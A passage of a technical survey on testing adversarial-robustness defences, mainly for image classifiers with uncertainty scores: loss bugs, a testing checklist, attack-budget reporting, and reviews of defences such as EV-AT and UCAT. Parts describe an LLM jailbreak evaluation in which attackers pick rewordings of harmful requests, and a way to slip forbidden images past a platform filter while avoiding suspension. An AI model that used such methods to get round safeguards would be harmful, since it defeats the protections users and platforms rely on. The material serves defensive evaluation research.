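The correct loss starts at zero and has no upper limit:

| Averaged prediction, ten classes | Correct loss | Loss with second softmax |
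|---|---|---|
| Right class 100% | 0 | 1.46 |
| Right class 90%, the rest spread evenly | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| All classes 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Right class 1%, one wrong class 99% | 4.61 | 2.45 |

The narrow range doesn't by itself defeat PGD, which ignores the size of the gradient. With two classes, the faulty loss is $-\ln\sigma(2\bar p_y-1)$, which rises whenever $\bar p_y$ falls, so its gradient has the same sign as the correct one and PGD takes the same steps, apart from rounding errors. Smith and Gal's network had only two classes, so the second softmax probably did less harm there than the other faults. With more classes, the second softmax can also change the direction of the gradient, because the faulty loss depends on how probability is split among the wrong classes.

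The error does more damage when the attack depends on the gradient's size, as it does with a weighted sum of label loss and entropy. For two classes, the second softmax roughly halves the label gradient when the defence gives the right class a probability of 99%, and makes it 69 times smaller when that probability is 1%. In the previous section's two-class example, where the input starts at 99%, the largest entropy weight $\lambda$ that lets the attack move towards the wrong label drops from 0.22 to 0.12, so an attack with a weight of 0.15 would fail only because of the error.

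The simplest fix is to pass $\ln\bar p_k$ to the software rather than $\bar p_k$. Since $e^{\ln\bar p_k}=\bar p_k$ and the probabilities sum to 1, the second softmax changes nothing, and the software computes the loss of the average. Feng's team instead removed the softmax from the loss and added a tiny constant inside the logarithm to avoid computing $\ln 0$.

### A checklist, in order

The early checks are the cheapest, and a fault they reveal would spoil the later ones. Feng and colleagues recommend most of these steps.

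1. **Loss on clean images.** Compute the attack's loss on clean images that the defence classifies correctly with near certainty. It should be close to zero. A value near 1.46 with ten classes, or 0.31 with two, points to a second softmax, and passing log-probabilities corrects it. A correct loss can still have a wrong gradient, for instance because a preprocessing step has no derivative.

2. **Share of zero gradients.** If an attack leaves many pixels unchanged, record at each step how many images have a gradient of exactly zero, both for the averaged prediction and for individual members. Zeros in the individual members suggest a numerical fault, which 64-bit arithmetic or a loss on the logits may repair. If the members' gradients are large and only their average is small, they may really be cancelling, and a random start is worth trying. Nonzero gradients are no guarantee either, since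 they can point the wrong way.

3. **Scale of the logits.** Gaps between logits in the tens or hundreds cause the zeros. Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient, but the tester must score the result on the original defence, because the division can change the averaged answer. Three members with margins of 200, −50 and −50 give the right class an average of 33%, and after division by 100 they give it 55%. Logits of a normal size rule out only this one cause of masking.

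4. **Normalisation fixed, dropout on.** Many software libraries switch both with a single setting, so testers easily get one of them wrong. Run the same image in two different batches with the same dropout mask, and the output should be identical. Run it with two different masks, and the output should differ. If either test fails, set the two kinds of layer separately. This doesn't catch errors in the images themselves, such as Smith and Gal's clipping, so the tester should also look at some images and check their range of values.

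5. **A larger radius.** Increase the radius until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so a classifier that always answers can get at most 10% right when there are ten equally common classes. A defence that refuses the grey square would still score well, so robust accuracy with rejection needs a radius of 1. The attacker can then submit a clean image of another class that the defence accepts. If the attack still fails, starting it from such an image helps to find the fault. An attack that succeeds at a huge radius may still be weak at the radius that matters.

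6. **More steps.** Compare one step with 40, then with several hundred, and plot the loss. If FGSM beats PGD, or the loss jumps up and down, the step size is the first suspect. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the longest run, the attack needs more steps or fewer noisy gradients. A flat curve may only mean that the attack is stuck, so the tester should also try several random starts.

7. **Transfer from a deterministic copy.** Switch dropout off, or fix one or a few posterior samples, attack that network, and test the results on the real defence. If this beats the direct attack, the defence is masking its gradients, and the transferred images make good starting points for a second attack. TransferPGD+ begins this way. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, as with the attack on the mean network.

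8. **A gradient-free attack.** Random noise comes first because it is almost free, followed by an attack that uses only queries. If either finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs repair. Random defences make query attacks difficult. Suppose an attack like ZOO estimates a slope by moving a pixel 0.0001 each way, and the loss varies by 0.01 between draws. The estimate then has a standard error of about 70. Using the same random draws for both queries removes most of this noise, and so does a larger movement. Even then, failure may only show that the attack had too few queries.

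9. **AutoAttack.** This suite adjusts its own step size, so it can find errors that a badly tuned PGD attack misses. Its mode for random defences averages gradients over several draws but leaves out the suite's query-based attack, so it doesn't replace the previous check. Its successes also need checking on new draws. Feng's team didn't run it, because PGD had already broken every network they tested. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, so it doesn't test the uncertainty score.

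It also helps to run the same attack code on an ordinary network with the same design and training data. When Feng's team did this, their attack broke the ordinary networks too, so the code worked. In the revised MNIST experiments of Bortolussi and colleagues, the ordinary network kept 33.4% at the smaller radius of 0.1. That may be its true robustness, or the attack may have been weak. Running the attack for longer on the ordinary network would be an easy way to find out.

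## Report the attack budget and how it was divided

An attack that passes all these checks still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. To judge how tight the bound is, readers need to know how much computation the attack used on each input and how it divided that computation. Many papers give only a name and a number, such as "PGD-40".

### What "PGD-40" leaves out

"PGD-40" means 40 steps of PGD. Against a defence that averages random draws, those steps could take 40 gradient passes, or 2,000 with ten draws per step and five restarts. Readers also can't tell from the name whether the steps attacked the label, the uncertainty or both.

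In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the fuller notation PGD-$k\times r$ for $k$ steps with $r$ restarts. Even this needs explaining, because they run all $r$ restarts at each of two step sizes, so PGD-10×5 is ten runs of ten steps, or 100 gradient passes per image. PGD-200×5 is 2,000 passes.

They ran both attacks on 42 pretrained image networks and measured how many correctly classified images survived, with the right class still outscoring its original closest rival. Survival fell from 60.1% under the short attack to 8.4% under the long one for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for another, DINO ViT-S/16. Across all 42 networks, survival under the short attack had almost no relation to how far it fell under the long one (a rank correlation of −0.006), so readers can't correct a short attack's result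 by subtracting a standard amount.

### The cost of attacking one input

Let $R$ be the number of restarts, and let stage $j$ of the attack take $T_j$ steps with $n_j$ random draws at each step. The number of gradient passes for one input is

$$C=R\sum_j T_j\,n_j$$

For PGD+ this gives $40\times10+40\times10=800$ passes, and with five restarts of both stages it would give 4,000.

A comparison is misleading if one side gets the extra restarts. Suppose two defences classify every clean image correctly, and a single 800-pass run fools either of them on any image with probability 20%. If a tester attacks the first defence once and the second with five independent restarts, the first keeps 80% accuracy and the second keeps $0.8^5\approx33\%$, although they are equally weak. A new attack with five restarts would beat an identical old attack with one restart by the same margin. (Real restarts often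 fail on the same images, so the gap is usually smaller.)

Two attacks on the same defence should be compared using the same number of passes. This rule can be unfair when comparing two defences, because 800 passes allow 800 attack steps against an ordinary network but only 80 against a randomised one if each step uses ten draws. For a claim about worst-case robustness, each attack should run until more passes stop improving it, even if one defence requires far more passes than the other.

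A paper should also state the unit it uses to measure the attack budget. Some researchers count the forward and backward halves of a gradient pass separately, so 800 gradient passes become 1,600 "queries". *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes attacks that skip some of the network's layers at some steps, so a step can use less computation than a full pass. For attacks on language models, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. Its total includes the target's forward and backward passes, any second model that proposes prompts, and the model that judges the responses, so readers can compare very different attacks on one scale.

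### What to state

The middle column below gives an invented example for a dropout defence. The right-hand column gives a mistake that each entry would help a reader notice.

| Item | Illustrative entry | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, measured from the original image | A second stage that measures its radius from the first stage's result |
| Loss in each stage | Cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, then its entropy | Averaging the members' separate losses |
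| Steps in each stage | 40, then 40 | Too few label steps to change the answer |
| Step size | 0.8/255 in both stages | Steps so large that the attack can't settle |
| Samples per step | 10 new dropout masks | Gradients that are mostly noise |
| Restarts | 5 random starts, each running both stages | Extra attempts for one side of a comparison |
| Stopping rule | None: every run takes all 80 steps | Stopping near the boundary, where uncertainty is high |
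| Input kept | Wrongly labelled stage endpoint with the lowest entropy, chosen from ten on 50 new masks | Losing a successful input because later steps spoiled it |
| Samples for the final score | 100 masks not used before | Counting a lucky draw as a success |
| Threshold | 0.8 bits, which rejects 5% of 1,000 separate clean images | Fitting the threshold to the attacked images |
| Number of inputs | The first 1,000 test images | Reading too much into a small difference |
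| Seeds | 3 trained networks, one attack seed each | Relying on one unusual training run |
| Total passes | 4,000 gradient passes per image, 12 million in all, plus 600 forward passes per image to choose and score | A total that does not match the other entries |

The number of inputs determines the sampling error. If robust accuracy is near 50%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way with 1,000 images and about 10 points with 100. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the strength of the attack.

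For defences that refuse inputs, Carlini and colleagues also suggest a curve showing how the threshold affects accuracy on clean inputs. They recommend releasing the code and the exact trained network, ideally with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. When Athalye's team retested the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

### The same attack in different software

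An attack's name and settings don't fully specify it, because software libraries implement attacks differently. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. They allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which they counted by wrapping the classifier in their own code. Capping iterations instead would have been unfair, because some attacks restart or tune themselves within an iteration. The wrapper also kept the best adversarial image found during the run, whereas many implementations return the last one.

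Their score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. For each attack they plot robust accuracy against the radius and compute the area $A$ under the curve. The combined attack uses the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image, which gives a smaller area $A^*$. If $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ the radius at which the combined attack fools the classifier on every image, then

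$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}$$

A score of 100% means that the attack did as well as the combination. Even one-step FGSM, repeated at different radii, scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a middling score does not show that an attack is strong.

In the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size) scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the original code and only about 26% in another library. The second version used five restarts instead of one. To find the smallest successful change, the attack has to run again at smaller and smaller radii, and the extra restarts used up the available passes before it found that change. On ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, two versions of APGD scored 97.0% and 39.1%, and their default losses differed. Cinà and colleagues found these differences in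 settings by inspecting the software and don't report changing one setting at a time, so other differences may have contributed to the gaps in score. A report should therefore name the library and version and list the default settings it relied on.

The number of passes is also an imperfect measure of running time. In the same tests, two nearly identical attacks from different libraries each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 282 seconds and the other 692.

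### Evidence that the attack has converged

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations changes nothing. For a random defence, the horizontal axis should be total gradient passes, since iterations hide the number of samples. These invented results show why one point on the curve is not enough:

| Gradient passes per image | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
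|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, defence A | 51% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy, defence B | 61% | 52% | 43% | 34% | 26% |

At 800 passes, B looks slightly better than A, but B's accuracy is still falling by eight or nine points with each doubling of the passes, while A's has nearly levelled off.

Huang and colleagues found a way to predict, with little compute, which networks' survival will keep falling as the attack gets more steps. For each image, they measure how much more an iterative attack lowers the correct class's lead than a single step does. They divide this difference by the drop that the gradient at the clean image predicts, and call the result drift. A network's median drift under the 10-step attack had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its loss of survival between 10 and 200 steps. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 points. The 11 networks with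 the highest drift were all among those 17, while choosing 11 by their survival under the short attack found only 5, about what random choice would give. None of the networks was a random defence, where gradient noise could also affect drift, so the measure needs testing on random defences before anyone relies on it.

Since a flat curve can also come from a stuck attack, the tester should report a sweep over several allocations at the same total cost, such as the five 800-pass attacks in the section on dividing the steps. The final figure is the worst case for each input over all of them, which is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack:

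$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,c_a(x)\ \le\ \min_{a}\,\frac1N\sum_{x}c_a(x)$$

Here $c_a(x)$ is 1 if the defence withstands attack $a$ on input $x$ and 0 otherwise.

Five attacks of 800 passes use 4,000 passes in total, so the fair comparison is with five restarts of the best single allocation. If the five attacks together break more inputs than the restarts do, the variety helped. Otherwise, the improvement over one run came from the extra computation.

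### Dividing a budget among several attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, choose such a mixture automatically. They build on AttackBench's optimality score and use attacks that search for the smallest successful change, so one run gives results for every radius. Each run may take up to 500 steps, which they count as 1,000 queries because each step has a forward and a backward pass.

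Their method starts with no attacks. At each step, it makes the permitted increase in one attack's queries that gives the largest gain in average optimality per added query. It stops when the budget runs out or no increase helps. They chose the mixtures on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The table shows how the method divided three budgets in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, including restarts and targeted runs.

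| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, loss on the logits | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Between the smallest and largest budgets, 6,900 of the extra 8,000 queries went to restarts. The first run of each form of APGD got 700 queries at every budget, although the cap was 1,000. For these networks, restarting an attack helped more than running it for longer. That may not hold for a defence with random predictions, where extra samples use passes that could otherwise go to restarts. The attacks aim only to change the predicted label, so the mixture of attacks would need new losses before it could test an uncertainty score.

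Scionis and colleagues compared their mixtures with AutoAttack at its usual radii. With 12,000 queries, the mixtures reduced robust accuracy on the 13 new networks by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) changes and 0.6 points more for $\ell_1$, but 0.2 points less for $\ell_\infty$. The 12,000-query mixtures used more computation, since AutoAttack averaged at most about 7,000 queries per image on these networks. However, AutoAttack used more than 5,800 $\ell_2$ queries on seven of the networks, and the 4,000-query mixture did better on all seven.

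AutoAttack's average number of queries per image ranged from 192 to 7,006 because it stops working on an image once it has fooled the classifier. The published figures are consistent with roughly 9,800 queries for each image on which the attack fails and about 200 for each of the others. The average can therefore be far below the number of queries used on the images where the attack fails, so a report should also give the maximum number of queries per image.

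Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by rejecting a new defence if it already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one did after 12,000, because further queries can only lower its score. But the established defence's score is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new one's. The rule works for comparing results on a fixed benchmark, but it can't prove which defence is more robust. It also assumes that the attack keeps its best result for each image and that scoring is not random.

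### Tuning cost and attack cost

A report should give the attack budget and the tuning budget separately. The attack budget is the computation an attacker uses on one input after fixing the settings, and the tuning budget is the computation the tester used to find those settings. For example, a tester might try 20 combinations of step size and allocation on 100 spare images, using 800 passes per image for each combination. Tuning then takes 1.6 million passes, and attacking 1,000 test images with the best combination takes another 800,000. If the tester instead runs all 20 combinations on every test image and keeps the worst result, the attack budget is 16,000 passes per image. Both are legitimate ways to find errors, but it would be wrong to call the second an "800-pass attack".

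Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that building their mixtures takes computation that the stated budget doesn't include. They first had to record how every attack progressed on the reference networks. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this took up to 60 runs of 1,000 queries for each image, five times their largest budget. The extra computation can be worthwhile if other people reuse the mixtures. Average optimality on the new networks stayed within 0.4 points of that on the networks used for tuning.

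Unequal tuning can bias a comparison as much as unequal restarts. A new attack with a carefully chosen step size will often beat an old one that uses its default. Cinà and colleagues mostly avoided this by running every attack with its default settings, but their ranking partly reflects how good each library's defaults are.

### When queries have different costs

An attacker without access to the weights may care less about the number of queries than about which ones attract attention. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider someone who wants to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter. Queries that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. If an unflagged query costs 1 and a flagged one costs $c^*$, then

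$$\text{total cost}=c^*N_{\text{flagged}}+N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

In their example, an account lasts for ten flagged queries or 2,400 unflagged ones, so $c^*=240$. Earlier "stealthy" attacks, which try only to avoid flagged queries, might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. That uses up about 427 accounts, 10 for the flagged queries and 417 for the unflagged ones. An ordinary attack with 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, would need a similar number of accounts, about 502, despite making about a hundredth as many queries.

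Salmani and colleagues reduce the total cost partly by changing how the attacker searches for the boundary between flagged and unflagged images. Ordinary binary search tests the midpoint, so about half its queries are flagged. Their version tests a point $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the unflagged end of the remaining interval to the flagged end. With $c^*=9$, only one query in ten should be flagged. With $c^*=1000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method. They report improvements of up to 40% over existing attacks in some settings. The same accounting would suit a selective classifier that sends refused inputs to a human reviewer, so a query-based test should report accepted and refused queries separately.

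Some defences aim only to increase the number of queries an attack needs. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the probabilities that a classifier returns so that an attacker who estimates gradients from them searches in the wrong direction. The defence never changes the predicted label, so every adversarial image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. Its robust accuracy therefore means little without the query limit. Javeri and colleagues use "budget" for the number of queries, the size of the change to the image and the permitted distortion of the probabilities, so "budget" alone in a results table could mean any of these.

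### When the defender also has a budget

A defence may also need samples, and its budget can differ from the attacker's. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) varied one budget while fixing the other. They tested three language models on 100 harmful requests, each reworded in nine ways. For each request, the attacker chose the rewording with the highest estimated risk of a harmful response, either before or after a defence reacted. The defence made the model less likely to begin its response with tokens (words or parts of words) that had often led to harmful text.

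The attacker estimated the risk from 4, 8 or 16 sampled continuations, called probes, for each of the 100 most likely first tokens. The defender always used a separate set of 16. Zhou and Wang scored the result on the remaining continuations, so neither side's samples affected the final score. They repeated the random split 20 times. The table gives the average risk that remained after the defence.

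| Model | Attacker's choice based on | 4 probes | 8 probes | 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Risk before the defence | 0.530 | 0.552 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 | Risk after the defence | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 4 | Risk before the defence | 0.474 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| Gemma 4 | Risk after the defence | 0.618 | 0.635 | 0.638 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Risk before the defence | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
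| Qwen 3.8 | Risk after the defence | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.044 |

On both Gemma models, planning for the defence worked much better at every budget. On Qwen 3.8 it worked better only with 16 probes, so testing with 4 or 8 would have reversed the ranking. The small number of samples may explain this, because with 4 probes the estimate for one token can take only five values, the lowest of which is 0.1, while the risks left on Qwen 3.8 were all below 0.05.

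The attacker also needs far more sampling than "16 probes" suggests. With 100 tokens and nine rewordings, 16 probes require 14,400 sampled continuations per request. The reversal on Qwen 3.8 is less certain than the Gemma results because the final difference is under 0.01, Zhou and Wang give no error ranges for it, and the 20 splits all reuse the same stored continuations.

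## Judge how recent uncertainty-aware defences were tested

Two recent defences, one for ordinary image classifiers and one for a vision-language model, were tested with long runs of PGD and AutoAttack. That is a demanding test for a classifier that always gives a prediction, but neither defence was tested with an attack described as targeting its uncertainty score. The published figures still give some indication of what such an attack could change.

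### Evidential adversarial training

Adversarial training usually relies on attacks on the label. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, altered the training images to distort the network's evidence instead. Their method, EV-AT, trains an evidential network with Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_c$. At each training step, PGD looks for the permitted change that moves the logarithms of these parameters furthest from their values on the clean image. The network then learns to fit the clean label while keeping the two sets of parameters close:

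$$L_{\text{clean}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D\big(\ln\alpha,\ \ln\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two sets and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

EV-AT refuses an input when the entropy of its averaged prediction is above a threshold. The averaged prediction is the softmax of $\ln\alpha$, so the network answers and refuses exactly as an ordinary classifier with logits $\ln\alpha_c$ would. The total evidence affects training but not the decision. This makes EV-AT easy to attack adaptively. The network is deterministic, so an 80-step attack on both the label and the entropy takes only 80 gradient passes.

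EV-AT's training attack can't replace that test, because it rewards any large change in the evidence, including one that makes the network refuse.

Sournac and colleagues prove that small changes in $\ln\alpha$ cause only small changes in the entropy, so the decision to accept or reject an input does not change if its entropy is far enough from the threshold. For example, if an attack can change every $\ln\alpha_c$ by at most 0.2, it can shift about 10% of the probability between classes. With ten classes, their bound allows the entropy to change by 0.54 nats, nearly a quarter of its maximum of 2.30. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs whose entropy is more than 0.54 nats from the threshold. It also requires a proven limit on the change in $\ln\alpha$, which neither training nor a PGD test provides.

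### AutoAttack and PGD give different answers

The final tests used AutoAttack and PGD with 20 and 100 steps, which differ from the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy under attack by only about a quarter of a point on average, so the label attack had nearly converged. AutoAttack lowered it by a few more points. These results are reasonable evidence for the accuracy figures.

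The main uncertainty score is the AUGRC, the area under a generalised risk-coverage curve. At each threshold, the generalised risk is the share of *all* inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the AUGRC averages this over all coverages. Lower is better. If $a$ is the accuracy and $A$ is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, then

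$$\text{AUGRC}=\tfrac12(1-a)^2+(1-A)\,a(1-a)$$

The first term depends only on accuracy, and the second on how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. ($A$ is also an AUROC, but it compares right and wrong answers, whereas the AUROC in the section on scores compares clean and attacked inputs.)

The table gives results for a WideResNet, a large image classifier, trained with the simplest of four data-augmentation schemes. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are strong forms of adversarial training that don't use evidential outputs. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

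| Training | Accuracy, AutoAttack | $A$, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Accuracy, PGD-100 | $A$, PGD-100 | AUGRC, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6 | 97.5 | 12.3 | 54.4 | 77.7 | 15.9 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9 | 93.9 | 11.3 | 59.1 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 93.2 | 11.3 | 59.4 | 77.7 | 13.6 |
| EV-AT | 55.4 | 97.0 | 10.7 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 13.6 |

AutoAttack causes more errors than PGD, but PGD degrades the uncertainty estimates much more. For EV-AT, poor separation of right and wrong answers adds 0.75 points to the AUGRC under AutoAttack and 5.1 points under PGD.

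The difference probably comes from what each attack returns when it fails. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image, so images that the network still classifies correctly keep their low, clean uncertainty. PGD returns an altered image either way, and pushing an image towards the decision boundary without crossing it raises its uncertainty. If so, the 97% is weak evidence of how well EV-AT would resist an attacker trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The PGD figure is also ambiguous, since $A$ can fall because wrong answers became more certain or because right answers became less certain.

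The choice of attack also affects the comparison between defences. EV-AT's AUGRC is about 0.6 points better than its nearest rival's under AutoAttack, but only 0.02 points better under PGD-100, which is far less than the variation between training runs. With another augmentation scheme, Cutout, EV-AT still leads by 0.64 points under PGD-100.

It is not entirely clear which uncertainty score produced EV-AT's main results. Sournac and colleagues describe entropy as its rejection score, but they also report a separate comparison in which every method uses entropy. There, the rival methods' figures match those in the main results, but EV-AT's are worse. With Cutout, its AUGRC under PGD-100 rises from 12.8% to 13.1%, and its lead over TRADES-AWP falls to 0.27 points. With the AugMix scheme, the lead is 0.12 points. EV-AT still has the best average over clean and attacked images, mostly because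 it does better on clean ones.

An attack aimed at the refusal rule could change these numbers a great deal. If it caused the same errors as AutoAttack but made every wrong answer more certain than every right one, $A$ would be zero and the AUGRC would be $(1-a^2)/2$, or 34.7% for EV-AT instead of 10.7%. Nothing suggests that an attacker could reach that limit, but the published tests don't show how close one could get.

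Sournac and colleagues also report the share of attacked inputs each system can answer while keeping the error rate among those answers at 5%. With AugMix under AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP could answer 26% and IKL-AT 23%, and EV-AT could answer a larger share than either. Setting the threshold for a 5% error rate requires the attacked images and their labels, so the measure doesn't show what happens at a threshold fixed on clean images.

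### Whether ordinary adversarial training is enough

Ledda and co-authors claimed in 2024 that ordinary adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, without a special defence. This is plausible because, if training limits how far an attack can move the logits, it also limits how far the attack can move anything computed from them, including entropy.

Even a network with perfect robust accuracy can be vulnerable to the underconfidence attacks described earlier, which can force refusals without changing the predicted label.

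One of Sournac and colleagues' own comparisons gives the claim some support. They trained a version of EV-AT on images altered to raise the ordinary cross-entropy, and kept the rest of the method. With AugMix, this version had a better AUGRC than the full method, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack (6.4% against 6.7%), but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (54.9% against 56.2%). So good uncertainty scores didn't require an attack designed to distort the evidence, at least under label attacks. This version still aligned the evidence on clean and attacked images, so it wasn't quite ordinary adversarial training.

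The benchmark also shows that better robust accuracy doesn't always bring better uncertainty estimates. Across the four augmentation schemes, IKL-AT had a higher average accuracy over clean and attacked images than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0% against 7.9%). Every network in the benchmark had some form of adversarial training, so the results can't show how much it would improve an ordinary network's uncertainty estimates. Testing the claim properly would require attacks that raise and lower uncertainty directly.

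### Fine-tuning CLIP for calibrated uncertainty

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog". It can therefore handle classes for which it has had no labelled training images. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD, AutoAttack and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss (CW) all lowered the original CLIP's entropy as well as its accuracy on most of 16 datasets, so the model became more certain as it made more errors.

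Their defence, UCAT, turns CLIP's similarity scores into Dirichlet parameters. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class $k$, then

$$\alpha_k=\exp\Big(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\Big)$$

UCAT fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on images attacked with PGD, using two loss terms. One rewards the right label on the attacked image. The other is a KL divergence that pulls the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution towards the clean image's, so the network learns to give the same output with and without the attack. As in EV-AT, neither term directly rewards higher uncertainty when the attack succeeds.

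The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets at a radius of 1/255, after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR are earlier ways of fine-tuning CLIP for robustness.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 31.6% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
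| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

UCAT keeps more clean accuracy than the other two and is about as robust as TGA-ZSR. The comparison depends partly on PCAM, a set of medical images with only two classes, where TGA-ZSR scored 49.9% on clean images and 48.0% under AutoAttack. A model could get about the same scores by giving nearly every image the same label, which would make it robust but useless. Without PCAM, UCAT's average lead over TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack grows from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

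With stronger training, UCAT kept 20.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, and two further attacks, CAA and A³, were slightly weaker. Lu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they don't describe any of their attacks as targeting the uncertainty. They measured uncertainty on images produced by attacks that were trying to change the label. They report that UCAT had a lower calibration error than the other methods and that its uncertainty identified errors better.

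UCAT also restored the expected pattern, in which attacked images have higher entropy than clean ones. That can happen just because the attack changes the logits less. For example, with two classes, a clean image on which the right logit leads by 4 has an entropy of 0.13 bits. On a fragile model, the attack might reduce this lead by 12, to −8, giving a wrong answer with an entropy of only 0.004 bits. On a more robust model, the same attack might reduce it by 5, to −1, giving an answer that is still wrong but has an entropy of 0.84 bits.

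With two classes, this is real protection, because the attacker reaches the limit of the perturbation radius before producing a confident error. But CLIP often chooses among a hundred or a thousand classes, so an attack towards the most likely wrong class might still lower the entropy. One could also test the calibration claim with the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks of Obadinma and colleagues.

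The label attacks also had weaknesses. PGD's step size was 1/255, equal to the smaller attack radius, so it couldn't make fine adjustments at that radius. This probably had little effect on the results, because AutoAttack, which chooses its own step size, lowered UCAT's accuracy by only another 1.6 points. Lu and colleagues ran AutoAttack in its mode for randomised defences, although UCAT isn't randomised, and that mode leaves out the suite's query-based check for gradient masking.

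One of the comparisons also contains an error. For the original CLIP model, one table gives 5.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, but the main results give 0.5%. All 16 scores behind the higher figure match those listed elsewhere for A³ at 2/255, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The mistake makes UCAT's improvement look like 25 points instead of 30.

### Uncertainty scores that depend on scaling

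Lu and colleagues split UCAT's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, the expected entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, and an epistemic part:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}=\frac{C}{\alpha_0+C}$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. The formula gives extremely small values here. In a ten-class problem, even if an image had zero similarity to all ten texts, each $\alpha_k$ would be about 1.6 million and the epistemic uncertainty would be below one in a million.

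To get usable numbers, they pass the scores through a smoothing function and use different temperatures, which rescale the logits, for the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that this changes only the size of the values and not their order, so it can't affect an AUROC. That isn't true in general. Take two predictions over three classes:

| Prediction | Entropy | Entropy after doubling the logits |
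|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 / 0.44 / 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Entropies are in nats. The first prediction starts out more uncertain than the second and ends up less uncertain. When the evidence is large, aleatoric uncertainty nearly equals this entropy, so the temperature can change which inputs a system rejects first. The effect on the reported scores may be small, but a tester has to attack the score with the same scaling that the defence uses.

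### When the strongest attack gets the fewest queries

The tests of a confidence-adaptive malware defence from November 2025 have a different problem. The most successful attack, BPDA with EOT, succeeded 31.5% of the time but had at most 50 queries, while a weaker attack had 5,000.

If BPDA averaged ten random draws at each step, for example, 50 queries would be enough for five steps. The obvious next test is to give the stronger attack 5,000 queries as well and see whether its success rate keeps rising.

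### A Bayesian model of the attacker

Most defences prepare for one particular attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead treats the attack as unknown and gives it a probability distribution, $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$. Here $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ is the chance that an attacker who starts from the clean input $x$ submits $x'$ when the defence has weights $\theta$. The distribution could describe random noise, PGD with uncertain settings, or a mixture of several attacks.

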